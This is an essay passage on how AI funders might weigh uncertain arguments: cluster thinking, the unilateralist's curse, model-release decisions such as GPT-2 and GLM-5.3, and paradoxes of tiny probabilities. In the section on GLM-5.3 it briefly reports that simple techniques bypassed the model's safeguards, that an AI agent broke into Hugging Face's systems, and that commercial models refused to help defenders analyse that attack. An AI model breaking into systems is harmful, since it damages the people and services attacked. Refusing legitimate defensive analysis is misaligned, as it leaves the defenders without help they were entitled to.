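In the technical companion to his post, Karnofsky describes how the weighing might work. Each perspective gives an estimate *e* of an action's value, with an uncertainty *u*, which is the standard deviation of what the estimate might become if someone corrected and completed the model. In the simplest case, each estimate gets a weight of one over its squared uncertainty:

combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

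An explicit model might value an AI grant at +4, with an uncertainty of 3, while two outside estimates, perhaps one from a track record and one from a group of experts, are −2 and −1, with an uncertainty of 2 each. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives weights of 1/9, 1/4 and 1/4, and a combined estimate of −0.5. The funder therefore refuses the grant, although the explicit model gave the largest figure and a simple average would have been positive.

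The table shows what happens if only the explicit model changes.

| Explicit estimate | Its uncertainty | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| +400 | 300 | −1.5 |
| +400 | 3 | +71.5 |
| +4 | 2 | +0.3 |
| +2 | 1.5 | +0.1 |

When the estimate and its uncertainty are both 100 times larger, the claim counts for less, and the result falls to about −1.5, which is what the outside views would give alone. But the formula itself does not limit the explicit model's influence. If the estimate rises to +400 and the uncertainty stays at 3, the explicit model dominates the result. The limit comes from assuming that bigger claims are also more uncertain, as Karnofsky had already done in a 2011 model for GiveWell.

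An extreme case shows Karnofsky's reason for the assumption. Suppose a donor is told that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. The donor has no idea how likely this is and, not wanting to seem overconfident, puts the chance at one in a million. The expected benefit is then 10⁴⁴ lives, which makes the donation look better than any alternative. The donor has gone from being confused to being certain of something very surprising. Karnofsky's approach keeps the estimate but treats it as so uncertain that it hardly affects the decision.

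The last two rows show how someone could change the funder's mind. Reducing the uncertainty from 3 to 2 makes the combined estimate positive, which fits Karnofsky's advice to strengthen an argument's support instead of just pointing out that nobody has found a flaw. Halving both the claim and its uncertainty also works, so a modest version of an argument can persuade the funder even when a bold one doesn't. This is strange, but it may be right if a very large estimate is itself a sign of error. A comment in *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that top performers aren't the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability. The commenter worried that this might apply to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers.

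The choice of weights also matters in practice. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a reanalysis of GiveWell's estimates that averaged a model based on direct evidence with one based on indirect evidence. For one program, the indirect model received three quarters of the weight because it had less variance, which put the estimated benefit about 20% below GiveWell's. Other weights could make the benefit about 50% lower than GiveWell's earlier figure or about 40% higher. Clean water would still be beneficial, but a change that large could easily reverse the sign of an AI grant's estimated benefit if the estimate is close to zero.

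The formula also assumes that the perspectives' errors are uncorrelated, which Karnofsky acknowledged isn't right.

### When perspectives flatly disagree

In a comment on the original post, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that the truth usually lies between the models. He argued that if two models give radically different answers with about equal confidence, we should conclude that one is badly wrong.

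The formula handles this case poorly. Suppose a grant's value is +10 under one perspective and −10 under another, each with an uncertainty of 1. The combined estimate is zero, with an uncertainty of only 0.7. The funder is now more confident than before, but in a value that is almost impossible under either perspective. The grant is probably very good or very bad, and finding out which would be the most useful next step.

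Karnofsky agreed that people should often re-examine models that disagree, and pointed out that a common adjustment is to discard outliers, which pushes in the same direction as cluster thinking. A causal model and a track record are different ways of reasoning about the same grant, and each may contain some information. Karnofsky didn't see such perspectives as rival descriptions of the world, exactly one of which is true. Cotton-Barratt thought neither picture could be quite right, because no model is entirely accurate and the models aren't independent.

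This objection counts more against averaging perspectives than against consulting several of them. A funder who had only the +10 model would never have noticed the problem. For an AI grant, the disagreement might be about whether publishing a method helps other companies build stronger systems, and the funder could investigate that before making the grant. But reporting only the combined estimate would hide the disagreement.

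### Medians and means

Cotton-Barratt's other objection was to a numerical example, which Karnofsky (2014) set out in detail in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*. Alice is considering investing $1,000 in a friend's plan for a new smartphone operating system. She calculates that the investment is worth $20,000, but she wouldn't be surprised if the right figure were $20 or $20 million. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454, and two friends' opinions suggest about $500. Karnofsky combined the three models and got about $960.

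He then varied Alice's own model. The result fell to $896 when he made the model far more optimistic but also far more uncertain, and rose to $6,569 when he made it more robust. He concluded that a model's robustness matters more than the size of its estimate.

But these figures are medians, and expected value is a mean. The two differ enormously when there is a small chance of a huge payoff. Cotton-Barratt asked for the means, and Karnofsky supplied them:

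| Alice's own model | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | $961 | $5,289 |
| Wildly more optimistic and uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt replied that the wilder model had more than doubled the mean. This looks like a misreading, because the more robust model did that. The wilder one raised the mean by $21, less than half a percent. Karnofsky was therefore right that a wild estimate has little effect in this example, whichever measure we use.

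The first row is a bigger problem for him. If Alice invests $1,000, the median outcome is a small loss, while the mean, or expected value, is more than five times her investment. The sign therefore depends on the choice of statistic, because she should decline if she goes by the median and invest in the long shot if she goes by the mean.

Karnofsky explained that he and Jacob Steinhardt, who designed the distributions, had deliberately allowed for extreme outcomes so that nobody could say the result depended on ruling them out. This made the means unrealistic. Alice's own model had a mean of about $156 billion for a $1,000 investment. The explanation is fair, but with such unrealistic means, the example can't show that a cluster thinker who cares about expected value would turn down the investment.

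Cotton-Barratt also found a mistake. The companion piece claimed that combining a model with an extremely uncertain one would hardly change the result. This is true when the method multiplies the models' probability distributions. But the worked example takes their geometric mean, which can let a nearly uninformative model make extreme outcomes more likely and greatly raise the mean of the combined distribution. Steinhardt agreed, and said that he and Karnofsky had switched methods and forgotten to revise the claim.

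### Could a fuller model do the same job?

A sequence thinker might say that none of this requires cluster thinking. If an adviser knows that companies ignore safety research, the funder can lower the estimate for that step. If a policy could help in a second way, the funder can add that to the model. Anything a cluster thinker can explain clearly can go into a single calculation.

GiveWell has moved some way in this direction. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it guards against the optimizer's curse mainly by adjusting key inputs sceptically. For deworming, where the evidence of higher incomes comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment, GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. titotal respects this approach but isn't fully convinced, because it seems to treat each program in isolation and ignore that GiveWell selects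 the best-looking ones.

The fuller model works well for errors that somebody has already noticed. But it can't include a consideration that nobody has thought of, except as a general discount, and a big enough benefit will still be positive after the discount. Critics often say that sequence thinkers also draw causal diagrams with too few routes from an action to its effects, and then conclude that some step is essential. There seems to be little evidence on whether they make this mistake more often than anyone else.

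In practice a funder can both consult outside views and improve the model. An outside view that disagrees with the model gives the funder a reason to look for a missing step, and a better model may show why the outside view was wrong. Karnofsky observed that sequence thinkers often begin with naive questions but eventually understand a subject more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable beliefs and improve less with study.

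### When the default is unprecedented

The drunk person has a safe alternative, which is not to jump. Much of the case against unusual actions assumes a similar alternative, a normal course that other people have tried and that hasn't gone too badly. But building AI systems that might exceed human abilities in every field has no such track record. A funder who declines all the strange proposals leaves this process to continue, with its own unforeseen effects, so declining isn't safe in the way that not jumping is.

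So for AI, unknown considerations may count as heavily against the default as against unusual actions. Karnofsky himself notes that outside views rest on patterns from familiar contexts, and that making good predictions in radically unfamiliar ones takes a deeper kind of understanding. He also believes that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of, a fairly conventional rule of thumb that favours action, and he uses it to support work on global catastrophes.

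The premise still holds for some AI interventions. Lying to the public about a model's dangers or sabotaging a rival's research would be an unusual way to treat other people, and such plans have a long, bad track record that should count heavily against them. Paying for a new kind of test for AI systems is unusual mainly because the systems are new, so its lack of a track record is little evidence either way.

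The formula represents this through the uncertainty assigned to the outside views. The AI grant came out at −0.5 because the track record and the experts each had an uncertainty of 2, while the explicit model had 3. If both outside views come from fields that don't much resemble AI, their uncertainty may also need to be 3. All three perspectives then count equally, and the grant comes out at +0.3.

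## When several actors judge the same action

A funder who weighs the evidence well and refuses a harmful project doesn't stop it if another funder will pay for it. Many AI decisions are like this. If several companies or research teams could each publish the same method, it becomes public as soon as one of them does.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone. The most optimistic of them decides for everyone, so the group takes harmful steps too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed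 large areas of farmland.

### The most optimistic judge decides

In their model, each of *N* actors estimates an action's value, and each estimate equals the true value *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and favour neither side. Everyone cares only about the common good and acts if their own estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, each actor refuses with probability *F*(−*V*), so

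P(someone acts) = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose an action is worth −1 and each actor's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then proceeds by mistake 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If the five voted instead, a majority would favour the action only 3% of the time.

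The highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, as with the optimizer's curse, and more so in a larger group. Auction winners often overpay for the same reason.

Better individual judgment reduces the risk that someone takes a harmful action, but the risk still grows with the number of actors. If cluster thinking halved the standard deviation of every actor's error, the chance that at least one of five takes the harmful action would fall from 58% to 11%. With 30 such actors, it would be 50%.

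### Pooling and vetoing

Now suppose the action is worth +1, but any of the five can block it, as when a fund requires its managers to agree unanimously. Each has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a harmful one, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

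| How five actors decide | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |
| At least four must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Any of these rules, if all five make the same error | 16% | 16% |

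Pooling the five judgments, by voting or averaging, makes both sign errors rarer. Deferring to the most cautious judge blocks more harmful actions but also more good ones. If harmful and good actions are equally common, giving every judge a veto leads to the wrong decision 29% of the time, as often as acting whenever at least one judge approves. Letting one of the five, picked at random, decide would be wrong less often than either rule.

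A veto could still be worth having if harmful actions are far worse than missed opportunities. If taking a harmful action is 10 times as bad as missing a good one, the best voting rule in the table is to require four of the five actors to agree. The veto becomes the best rule only when the harmful action is about 150 times as bad. Some people may believe this about releasing a dangerous AI model, but justifying it takes a strong argument about the stakes, not just a general preference for caution.

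The last row of the table shows a limit of all these rules. If all five actors rely on the same mistaken study, their five opinions are no more informative than one. Real groups usually fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to act or veto alone, by just enough to remove the group's expected bias. The principle applies equally to vetoes because a fund manager who blocks a grant that four equally informed colleagues support is also acting unilaterally.

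The first suggested remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This is difficult if they don't know who else could act, or if the information is dangerous. They may also still disagree after hearing everything.

An actor can also correct for the curse without consulting the others, as a careful bidder does by offering less than an item seems to be worth. Suppose the true values of possible actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one of five actors has an estimate of +0.5. This estimate affects the outcome only if the other four have all decided not to act. If all four had estimates below zero, the action's expected value is about −0.7, and the fifth actor should not act either.

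On the same assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that each member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1. This rule cuts the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it raises the chance that nobody takes an action worth +1 from almost zero to 6%.

Each actor can use these figures only if it knows roughly how many others have considered the action. If four funders studied a proposal and rejected it, a fifth has good reason to hesitate, but their not funding it is no evidence that it's harmful if they never heard of it. For unusual AI projects, it is often hard to tell which has happened.

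The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to the group, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest actor decide would remove the group's bias, because height is unrelated to optimism. More practical rules are to follow laws and customs that already prevent lone action, to hold a majority vote, or to imagine how such a vote would go. As a precedent, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which they resumed under guidelines agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

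It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. In AI, anyone who considered a powerful model too dangerous to build has no model to release, so a vote among the companies that did build one would leave out many of the most worried people.

### Two copies of GPT-2

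In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and withheld the largest version because it worried about malicious uses such as spam and fake news. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would and to gain time for discussion.

A student, Connor Leahy, soon trained a copy and announced that he would release it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post, recounts how he published a long defence of his plan and asked critics to change his mind. An hour with three people from OpenAI didn't persuade him, but a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, did. Leahy came to think that researchers needed a norm of respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model, and he kept his copy private.

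The post presents this as a way of avoiding the curse, and Leahy did share his reasoning before acting. But it wasn't majority rule. He said that many people, perhaps even a majority, fully supported him, and he still stood by most of his original arguments. He deferred to the more cautious side for the sake of the norm. Little depended on the outcome, since his copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. (In an *Addendum*, he suggested it might still save someone computing time in building a better one.)

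Two master's students at Brown University instead reproduced GPT-2 and published their version's weights, the numbers that define a model's behaviour and let others run and modify it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing. They argue that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI released its own largest version 264 days after announcing GPT-2. Others had released larger models by then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B Release*.

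OpenAI and Leahy held back, but the public still got a copy from the team most willing to release one. This illustrates how one actor can decide for everyone, but it doesn't show that the decision was harmful.

The students' first argument also shows a limit of the model. If other teams are certain to release something equivalent, withholding one more copy prevents little harm. But the argument depends on how accurate the prediction about the other teams is. If every team reasons this way, they may all release a model that each would have kept private if it were the only team.

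### A more dangerous release

The same kind of decision came up in 2026 with much more at stake. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. These defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

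In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights at first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and published them two weeks later. During those two weeks, Z.ai had the model tested with selected security partners. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in the same period that open models with such skills would probably make cyber threats grow much faster, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

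Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders a limited period. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the best closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had already complained in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer makes such decisions on its own judgment, with no shared standards. Z.ai consulted others but made the decision alone.

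The unilateralist's curse may be only part of the explanation, because it assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Commey points out that keeping a model closed protects a company's subscription revenue, while publishing the weights can undercut a competitor and leave other people to suffer the harm from misuse. A company can therefore get the sign right and still choose the harmful option.

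It is also unclear whether the release was harmful. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute, and scattered defenders take about 17 months. Without a release, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year, compared with 50% for a scattered defender. Releasing the model raises both figures to 100%, which helps the defender more. But it helps casual attackers most, since they would probably never have found a substitute. With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and then release the weights. With other plausible numbers, it is better to keep the model closed or release it at once.

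One incident shows how a closed model can fail a defender. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but Commey reports that they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

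The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the autumn that little seemed to have changed since the release of GLM-5.3, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos had leaked. A wave of serious vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it. If informed people still disagree about the sign of a release's effect two months later, a vote beforehand would probably have been close, and its result would have depended heavily on who voted.

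### The curse as a reason to do nothing

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, complains that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Its author thinks that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage lone action more than enough, and lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and the medical pioneer Ignaz Semmelweis. The post argues that in most areas, anyone who wants to prevent an action should point to a specific harm.

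Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity might not have made history go better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. But they argue that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that if a group is already biased against lone action, the principle makes the bias worse. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already instinctively conform about as much as needed to counter the curse.

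The model shows how much a group can lose by correcting for the curse twice. Suppose four actors already act only on estimates above 1 because they are afraid of looking foolish, and this happens to be the right threshold for a group of four. If they then learn about the curse and raise the threshold to 2, the chance that nobody takes an action worth +1 rises from 6% to 50%. The chance that somebody takes one worth −1 falls only from 9% to about 0.5%.

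Whether a field needs the correction depends partly on its other safeguards. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and said that future AI would involve all three. His concern applies well to publishing a model's weights, which nobody can take back, but much less to a small grant for an unusual safety test, which the funder can decline to renew.

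Some warnings about the curse name a specific harm. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that an organization that starts an AI rights movement too early could provoke a backlash that makes later efforts harder. That claim gives other advocates much more to evaluate than the observation that nobody else has started such a movement.

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," in which people develop their own views of the world but use many such views to choose important actions. This is close to Karnofsky's advice to generate ideas with sequence thinking and choose among them with cluster thinking. The commenter also worried that people who fear the curse will discourage dissent as well as lone action. Discouraging dissent would make the vote less reliable, because the 3% error rate depends on five people making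 independent mistakes. If they adjust their opinions to match each other before voting, the rate rises back towards 16%.

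## How a limit on each argument's weight can hide a decisive one

A vote among honest, independent judges shows how many favour an action, but not how much depends on it. A judge who has noticed an enormous danger gets one vote, the same as a judge who thinks the action would look odd. Cluster thinking has a similar weakness by design, since it limits how much an uncertain argument can count, however much is at stake. Karnofsky was open about this limit in his post for GiveWell. One example he gave of what he tells people is that a factor could be a million times as important as the others, but that he doesn't want to give it a hundred times as much attention. Some of his readers worried that this approach would go wrong where the stakes were highest.

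### A larger universe

Rob Wiblin made the objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He imagined donors comparing a charity that makes space colonization more likely with one that helps people but has no expected effect on colonization. The donors believe that nothing exists beyond the solar system. Even so, the solar system is big enough that they give the space charity the maximum score of 5 for possible impact. It still loses once they combine all their criteria.

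Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, which makes the universe 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The donors reassess both charities, but the space charity already had 5 out of 5, so it loses again by about the same margin.

Karnofsky replied that each style of thinking leads to peculiar behaviour because each only approximates an ideal thought process. But he didn't accept that this behaviour was wrong. He thought an ideal reasoner who maximized expected value could react to the discovery in the same way, because an estimate shouldn't get more influence if its uncertainty grows along with it. He based his weighting formula on the same reasoning.

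That reply works better for some discoveries than for others. If the donors had raised their guess about the value of space by a factor of 10²², the new guess would be no more reliable than the old one. In Wiblin's story, though, the number of stars is well established. The donors are still unsure whether the charity's work changes the odds of colonization. A poor track record is evidence about those odds but not about the number of stars, so it gives the donors no reason to leave their estimate of the charity's value unchanged when that number goes up.

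The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested another solution a few days earlier. He thought that enormous gaps between causes usually appear because people count the largest possible gains for only one of them. Vaccinating children may also affect whether humanity eventually settles other planets, so a bigger universe would raise the stakes for both charities. Shulman expected that if people made the most ambitious case for every leading option, the results would be less than ten orders of magnitude apart in size, though they might differ in sign. Karnofsky agreed that this would bring the estimates closer together, but he couldn't say how much closer, because guesses about such indirect effects vary widely.

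### Fewer mistakes, but worse ones

Wiblin also conjectured that cluster thinking makes people right more often and improves the typical outcome, because one mistake in a calculation can't ruin the decision. But he suggested that it fails when a single insight matters far more than everything else, and those are the cases where a person could have done the most good. So it might lower the average outcome even though it makes mistakes rarer.

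Suppose a funder makes 95 ordinary decisions, each worth 1 unit if the funder gets it right, and 5 extraordinary ones worth 100 units each. The funder gets 70% of both kinds right with sequence thinking. With cluster thinking, the funder gets 90% of the ordinary decisions right but only 20% of the extraordinary ones. The funder is right more often with cluster thinking, about 87% of the time, but gains only 186 units, compared with 417 with sequence thinking.

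Karnofsky disagreed with the conjecture. He had meant his examples of the drunk person and the violent fanatic to show that sequence thinking leads to clearly irrational decisions, not just ones that usually turn out badly. The 70% used above for extraordinary decisions may be far too high, since a false claim about enormous stakes is exactly what misleads a fanatic. If sequence thinking got only 10% of those decisions right, it would yield about 117 units, less than cluster thinking.

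The dispute is therefore about how often extraordinary claims are true and how well each method picks out the true ones. There seems to be no record of past decisions that would settle this for AI. Wiblin admitted that people who rely only on sequence thinking can become fanatical and impossible to persuade that anything else matters. He still wanted to see more sequence thinking, because he worried most about people neglecting scale, but he didn't know anyone who favoured using a single method.

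Karnofsky thought that his division of labour between the two methods would help with the neglect of scale, if some people explored the causes that look most important and strengthened the case for them. This is reasonable if there is time, but a funder who has to decide this month can't wait five years for somebody to make an argument robust.

### The possible meltdown

Two days after Wiblin's comment, Beckstead gave an example in which refusing to do something would be weird, rude and against company policy, but you can imagine a way in which doing it would cause a nuclear meltdown. (Beckstead actually listed both sets of arguments as reasons against acting, which must be a slip.) He wanted a method that would let him refuse. More generally, he thought one very uncertain but very important perspective should be able to outweigh the others.

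The case for refusing looks overwhelming once the harms are given numbers. If being weird, being rude and breaking the policy are each a harm of 1 unit, and a meltdown is a harm of a million units, refusing is right whenever the chance of a meltdown is above 3 in a million. Counting the arguments would favour going ahead, three to one.

Karnofsky replied, as he had about the opera charity, that an argument's certainty sets only the maximum weight it can have. A moderately certain argument about a meltdown could therefore outweigh any number of complaints about rudeness. But he kept the rule that a sufficiently uncertain argument can't determine the decision, however important it would be if true. Without that rule, he thought, decisions would again depend heavily on one or two shaky guesses.

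Much therefore depends on what "I can imagine a way" means. An engineer who can describe each step from the action to the meltdown has at least a moderately certain argument. A visitor with a vague feeling about a red button may not, and Karnofsky's rule could lead the visitor to press it. That seems wrong when the visitor could easily wait and ask the engineer. A funder could reasonably be stricter with speculative arguments for doing something dangerous, like the drunk person's, than with speculative arguments for waiting, like the visitor's. An AI company about to publish a model's weights is in the visitor's position, because it can publish them next month instead but can't take them back afterward.

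Beckstead also tested the formula on two models of an action's value. One puts the value at 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and the other at 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives about 1,089. Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, since it makes a value near 1,000 almost impossible. He suggested averaging the two estimates, weighted by each model's probability, which would give 5,500 if the models were equally likely. Karnofsky defended the lower figure because 10,000 is even less likely under the first model than 1,000 is under the second. He considered the case strange, since the two models hardly overlap, and said that averaging by probability suits rival models when only one can be right.

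### The price of either policy

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) proved in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any rule giving weight to unlikely but important outcomes without letting them dominate the decision has at least one very unattractive feature.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with a probability of 99.9%, which seems an excellent deal. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks as good as the one before. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

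There are only three ways to avoid this result or live with it:

- A *timid* person turns down one of the swaps. At some point, a tiny drop in probability matters more to them than any increase in the prize, however large.
- A *reckless* person accepts the whole series. They will give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- Someone else may deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

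Karnofsky's weight limit depends on robustness, not probability, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But we can build a similar series that starts with a nearly certain argument that an action does 1 unit of good. Each later argument is slightly less robust than the one before and claims ten times as much good. Since the weight limit stops the last argument from determining the decision, at some step a slight loss of robustness must outweigh any increase in the size of the claim.

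Timidity has odd results elsewhere too. If value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people here can depend on what happened in distant galaxies. Suppose we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people. If enough good things had already happened far away, the total would be close to its limit and this help would add almost nothing. (Wiblin complained that news about distant galaxies made no difference when it should. Here it makes a difference when it shouldn't.)

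A timid person can also be extremely cautious about ordinary risks. Suppose one bet on a fair coin gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails, and another gives 10⁸⁰ years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the limit on value, the timid person prefers the first bet. Someone who ignores outcomes below some probability threshold avoids this problem, but would rather create one life with a probability just above the threshold than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

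Recklessness is no easier to accept. Imagine a lottery with a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If you maximize expected value, you would trade any prize you won for a fresh ticket, so the lottery is better than every possible prize. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless rule either leads to a puzzle of this kind or violates an even more obvious principle.

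Under weak assumptions, a reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value for as long as they had any doubt.

Being unsure whether to be reckless may not prevent recklessness. If someone gives even a 1% chance to a reckless moral theory and maximizes expected utility across theories, their own preferences become reckless, because a weighted sum has no upper limit if one of its parts has none. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this could be a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates discuss and compromise. This resembles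 a weight limit, since a theory doesn't get more seats when it implies higher stakes.

None of this settles whether a funder should limit the weight of arguments about AI. The chance that one grant prevents a catastrophe may well be tiny, so the paradox is relevant to how much a funder should care about long shots. But many considerations that could reverse a grant's sign have a 20% or 40% chance of being right, and a funder can give those full weight without being reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

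### Five votes and one premise

Most arguments add weight to one side or the other, but a crucial consideration can change what all the other arguments imply. Counting it as one more argument therefore misrepresents it, even when it is quite likely to be right.

Suppose that five perspectives favour a grant for openly published alignment research: a causal model, two advisers, a survey and a comparison with similar grants. All five assume that publication won't hasten the deployment of dangerous systems. If this is true, the grant is worth +1, and if it is false, the grant is worth −2. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that it is true. The grant's expected value is then

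0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

So the funder should refuse a grant that every perspective supports. Fifty more perspectives that rely on the same assumption would leave the expected value at −0.2. It is positive only if the assumption's probability is above two thirds, and none of the five verdicts is evidence about that.

If somebody raises the problem, a cluster thinker might add it as a sixth perspective, which is then outvoted five to one. Averaging doesn't help either, because five estimates of +1 and one of −2, weighted equally, give +0.5. Lowering every weight by the same proportion, on the grounds that all six estimates are uncertain, doesn't change the average.

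The weight limit can make things worse. The claim that publication hastens dangerous deployment is speculative, so a cluster thinker will be inclined to limit its weight. The opposite claim is just as speculative, but nobody limits its weight because nobody states it as an argument.

Beckstead described a related danger in his comment. If he has ten arguments for his view and someone refutes one, he may answer that he still has nine. He thought that a good cluster thinker should recheck the other arguments whenever one is badly weakened. This matters most when the refuted argument depended on a premise that the other nine share.

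A defender of cluster thinking can reply that not every perspective makes the assumption, since a track record of earlier publications should include any harm they did. But a funder who only counts citations, or checks whether earlier grantees finished their projects, leaves that harm out.

The funder in this example should next investigate whether publication hastens dangerous deployment. If a study could settle that question for certain, the funder would make the grant only when it was safe, for an expected value of +0.6. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would still raise the expected value to +0.32, before subtracting the study's cost. Karnofsky thought that cluster thinking encourages this sort of investigation, because it makes uncertain decisions look close and rewards people for strengthening their arguments. But a vote of five to none doesn't look close, so the funder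 is less likely to investigate.

### Voting on premises or on conclusions

One possible remedy is to ask people about the premises instead of the conclusion. Courts face the same choice. In an example from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

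| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each premise and apply the law to the results. Although every judge is consistent, the three majority positions contradict each other.

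Another of List and Pettit's examples shows a starker contradiction. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They think the guard is worth buying only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise has a two-to-one majority, yet all three workers oppose the purchase.

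List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike and always produce consistent collective views. To stay consistent, a group can ignore the majority on the conclusion, as when it votes only on the premises, or it can keep the majority's conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises.

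A funder's advisers could disagree in the same way. Suppose a grant is good only if the research makes AI systems safer and publishing it doesn't speed up dangerous deployment. One adviser doubts the first premise, another doubts the second, and the third accepts both. They would approve the grant if they voted on each premise separately, but reject it if they voted on the conclusion, as in cluster thinking. Voting on the conclusion is more cautious when a grant needs several things to be true, and bolder when any one of several benefits would be enough.

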